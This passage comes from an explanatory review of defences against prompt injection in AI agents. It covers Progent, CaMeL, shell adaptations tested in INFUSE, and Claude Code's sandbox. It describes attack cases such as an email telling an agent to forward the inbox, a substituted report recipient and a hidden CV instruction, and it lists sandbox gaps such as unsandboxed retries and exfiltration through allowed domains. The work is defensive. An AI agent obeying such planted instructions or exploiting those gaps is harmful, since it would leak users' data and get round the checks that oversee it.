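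In the Progent example, a user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. At first the rules allow only a search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to the user's own Slack account, so the model proposes new rules for reading email and posting to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model narrows the posting rule to that recipient. One of the recent messages contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. No rule allows the agent to send email, so Progent blocks the call, and the agent then posts the summary.

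The planted instruction might also fool the model that writes the rules. Progent deals with this by comparing each new policy with the old one. Let $A(P)$ be the set of tool calls that a policy $P$ allows. A new policy $P'$ takes effect automatically only if

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P),$$

meaning that it allows nothing the old policy would have blocked. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether logical conditions can all hold at once, makes the comparison. Any expansion needs approval. A fooled model can therefore propose a rule for sending email but can't put it into force.

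Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o on two benchmarks. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, the rates were 70.3% without it and 3.9% with it. The agent remained about as good at its ordinary tasks on both. But in these tests the system approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user, so the guarantee about expansions gave no protection. The low rates therefore mainly show that GPT-4o wrote sensible rules. The first set of rules, without updates, had already cut AgentDojo's rate to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first rules and every expansion, no attacks succeeded.

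Only 6% of updates on AgentDojo were expansions, so a user would face few questions, but some could be difficult. In the example, Alice's legitimate tasks and the stranger's instruction both arrive by email, and both lead to a request for more permissions. Progent at least gives the user a narrow question, such as whether this task should involve sending email. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that when people write the policies by hand, Progent's guarantees depend heavily on those policies being correct and complete.

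### Plans the attacker can't change

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, fixes the sequence of actions before the agent reads anything untrusted. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), one model reads the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted version of Python. An interpreter then runs the plan and calls the tools. A second model reads emails, web pages and other untrusted content, but it can only supply values to the plan, such as a date or an address.

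A user might ask the agent to send a report to the address given in a colleague's latest email. The plan is to find the email, extract the address and send the report. If the email also tells the agent to delete a folder, the folder is not deleted, because the plan contains no deletion. This is true whether the attacker wrote the instruction as a sentence or as a complete shell command.

The attacker can still change the address a report is sent to, so CaMeL records where every value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against a policy. A company's policy might, for instance, block sending a confidential report to an address that came from an outsider's email. Without a suitable policy, CaMeL would follow the plan correctly and still send the report to the attacker.

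*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that a plan written in advance also can't handle a task whose steps are in the untrusted content. That rules out working through a to-do list someone else wrote or following a project's installation notes, which are among the situations where injections work best. Better planning won't remove this limit, because the model can't plan steps it hasn't yet seen, though *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) predicts that CaMeL will reduce agents' usefulness less as models get better at planning and writing code.

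### The same ideas at a command line

Progent and CaMeL suit agents whose tools each do one job. In AgentDojo, sending an email and reading a file use different tools, so a rule can allow one and forbid the other. A coding agent may have only the shell, which can do both.

The *INFUSE* researchers adapted the two designs to an agent of this kind. Their version of Progent broke each command into the programs it would start and the places it would send or write data, then checked these against an allowlist derived from the user's task. Their version of CaMeL kept the idea of a data-flow policy that untrusted content can't change, but left out the interpreter and the second model. When either gate blocked a command, the harness substituted a fixed placeholder. Each model attempted about 200 combinations of task and attack under each condition:

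| Model | Attack success: no defence (%) | CaMeL-style (%) | Progent (%) | Tasks completed: no defence (%) | CaMeL-style (%) | Progent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27.3 | 31.5 | 35.0 | 48.5 | 41.5 | 43.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 32.7 | 31.9 | 30.5 | 23.6 | 25.0 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 46.5 | 43.0 | 43.0 | 54.0 | 31.5 | 17.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.5 | 55.2 | 63.5 | 71.5 | 64.5 | 25.5 |
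| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5 | 9.2 | 27.1 | Not recorded | Not recorded | Not recorded |

Neither gate clearly reduced attack success for any model. The only difference too large to attribute to chance is the increase in attack success for Claude Sonnet 4.6 under Progent. The Progent gate also cut completed tasks by roughly two-thirds or more for three of the four models with a recorded figure, so it blocked many commands, but not selectively enough to help.

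The scoring may understate how well the gates work, however, because the language model that judged the runs counted an agent as compromised if the injection influenced its actions or decisions. An agent that tried to follow the injection but had its command blocked could therefore still count as a successful attack. INFUSE also has a program that looks for concrete evidence of harm, which would be a better measure of a gate, but the published comparison uses only the judge's verdicts. This might explain why the rates hardly fell, but it doesn't explain why Sonnet's rose. A spending limit cut short many of Sonnet's runs in the main tests, though, which may have made its undefended rate look too low.

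The researchers limit their conclusion to their own adaptations, which seems right. Their results don't contradict the AgentDojo figures, but they are a reason to doubt that those figures would apply to an agent with a general-purpose shell.

### Sandboxes

Filters and policies check a command before it runs, while a sandbox limits what the program can do as it runs. Anthropic's current documentation for Claude Code draws this distinction. The agent's permission rules check the text of a command, and sometimes a second model also assesses whether it is safe. The operating system enforces the sandbox on the running command and any process it starts, so the limits hold "even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests". A sandbox is therefore the most suitable of these defences against harmful code in a package or script.

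With the sandbox on, a command can by default write only to the project's folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. The sandbox allows no internet addresses at first, and the user usually has to approve each new one. But the command can read most of the computer, including files that store passwords and keys, unless the user blocks them.

A sandbox's file and network limits depend on each other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that an agent with unrestricted network access could send out the user's login keys, while one with unrestricted file access could easily escape the sandbox and reach the network. Claude Code's sandbox also prevents commands from changing the agent's settings, because a command could otherwise grant itself more permissions.

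A sandbox can also reduce approval fatigue. Claude Code has a mode in which most commands run without asking the user for approval, as long as they stay inside the sandbox. The user then mainly has to approve commands that need something outside it, such as access to a new internet address.

The protection has several gaps, most of which the documentation states openly:

- The sandbox is off by default and doesn't work on Windows outside the Linux subsystem. If it can't start, Claude Code normally runs commands without it.
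- It covers shell commands only. The agent's own file tools, local MCP servers and some plugin processes run outside it.
- If a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent may try it again outside. The user normally has to approve this, but a rule that already allows the command also approves the second attempt. Users and administrators can turn these retries off.
- The network check looks at the name of the destination but by default not at what the command sends. Allowing a large site such as GitHub could therefore give stolen data a way out.

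*Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports weaknesses in the sandboxes of leading coding agents and warns of the danger of a program outside the sandbox reading what the agent produced inside it.

### If every attack ends in an action

These defences suggest an objection to the idea that the channel matters. A sentence, a command and a poisoned package all do harm only through some action, so a check that could detect every harmful action would stop the attack through any channel. Developers could then ignore the difference between language-based and code-based injection.

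This objection is largely right for many attacks. The language-based and code-based versions of a RedTeamCUA attack can reach the shell as the same command, and Operator's checks reduced the success of both by about three-quarters. A sandbox that blocks writes to system files blocks them whether the attacker supplied the command or the model composed it. The objection is strongest when the attack needs an action unrelated to the user's task, such as switching off the firewall while summarising an email.

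This kind of defence is weaker when the attacker misuses an action that the task requires. A rule that let Claude Sonnet 5 send the confidential report its user had asked for would also have let it send the report to the impostor. Shi and colleagues put such attacks outside Progent's scope, giving the example of an attacker who gets an agent to prefer one product among several valid options.

A more detailed check might catch the false recipient by tracing where the address came from, as CaMeL does. But such a check works only because it considers the surface where the address arrived, which makes the channel part of the defence. Tracing would help less with the choice of product, because the agent has to rely on the sellers' descriptions, and a misleading description comes from the same place as an honest one.

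Some attacks involve no tool call. If a hidden instruction in a CV leads a model to recommend an unsuitable candidate, the harm comes when the recruiter acts on the recommendation. All the successful attacks in LongPIBench were of this kind, since its models had no tools. Progent doesn't cover attacks on text answers. A defence could check the answer as it would an action, but it would then have to determine whether the answer is sound. A permission system doesn't help with that, and it is much harder than determining whether an agent may send email.

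Harmful code inside an approved command raises a different problem. A command filter can check the installation of a package, for example, but the harm comes from what the package does afterwards. In the Plugin4Shell case there was no tool call to check, because the harness installed the altered plugin itself. Someone defending the objection could reply that the check should apply to everything the running program does, which is roughly how a sandbox works. This solves most of the problem for theft and for damage to the rest of the computer.

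A sandbox doesn't solve the whole problem, because it has to let the agent do its job. A coding agent must be able to change the project's files, and so must many of the programs it runs. The rule-file attacks that put the attacker's action into one of the project's own programs needed only an edit to a file the agent was supposed to be working on. The harm would come later, when the developer ran the program outside any sandbox. To prevent that, a person or a scanner would have to check the code before anyone runs it.
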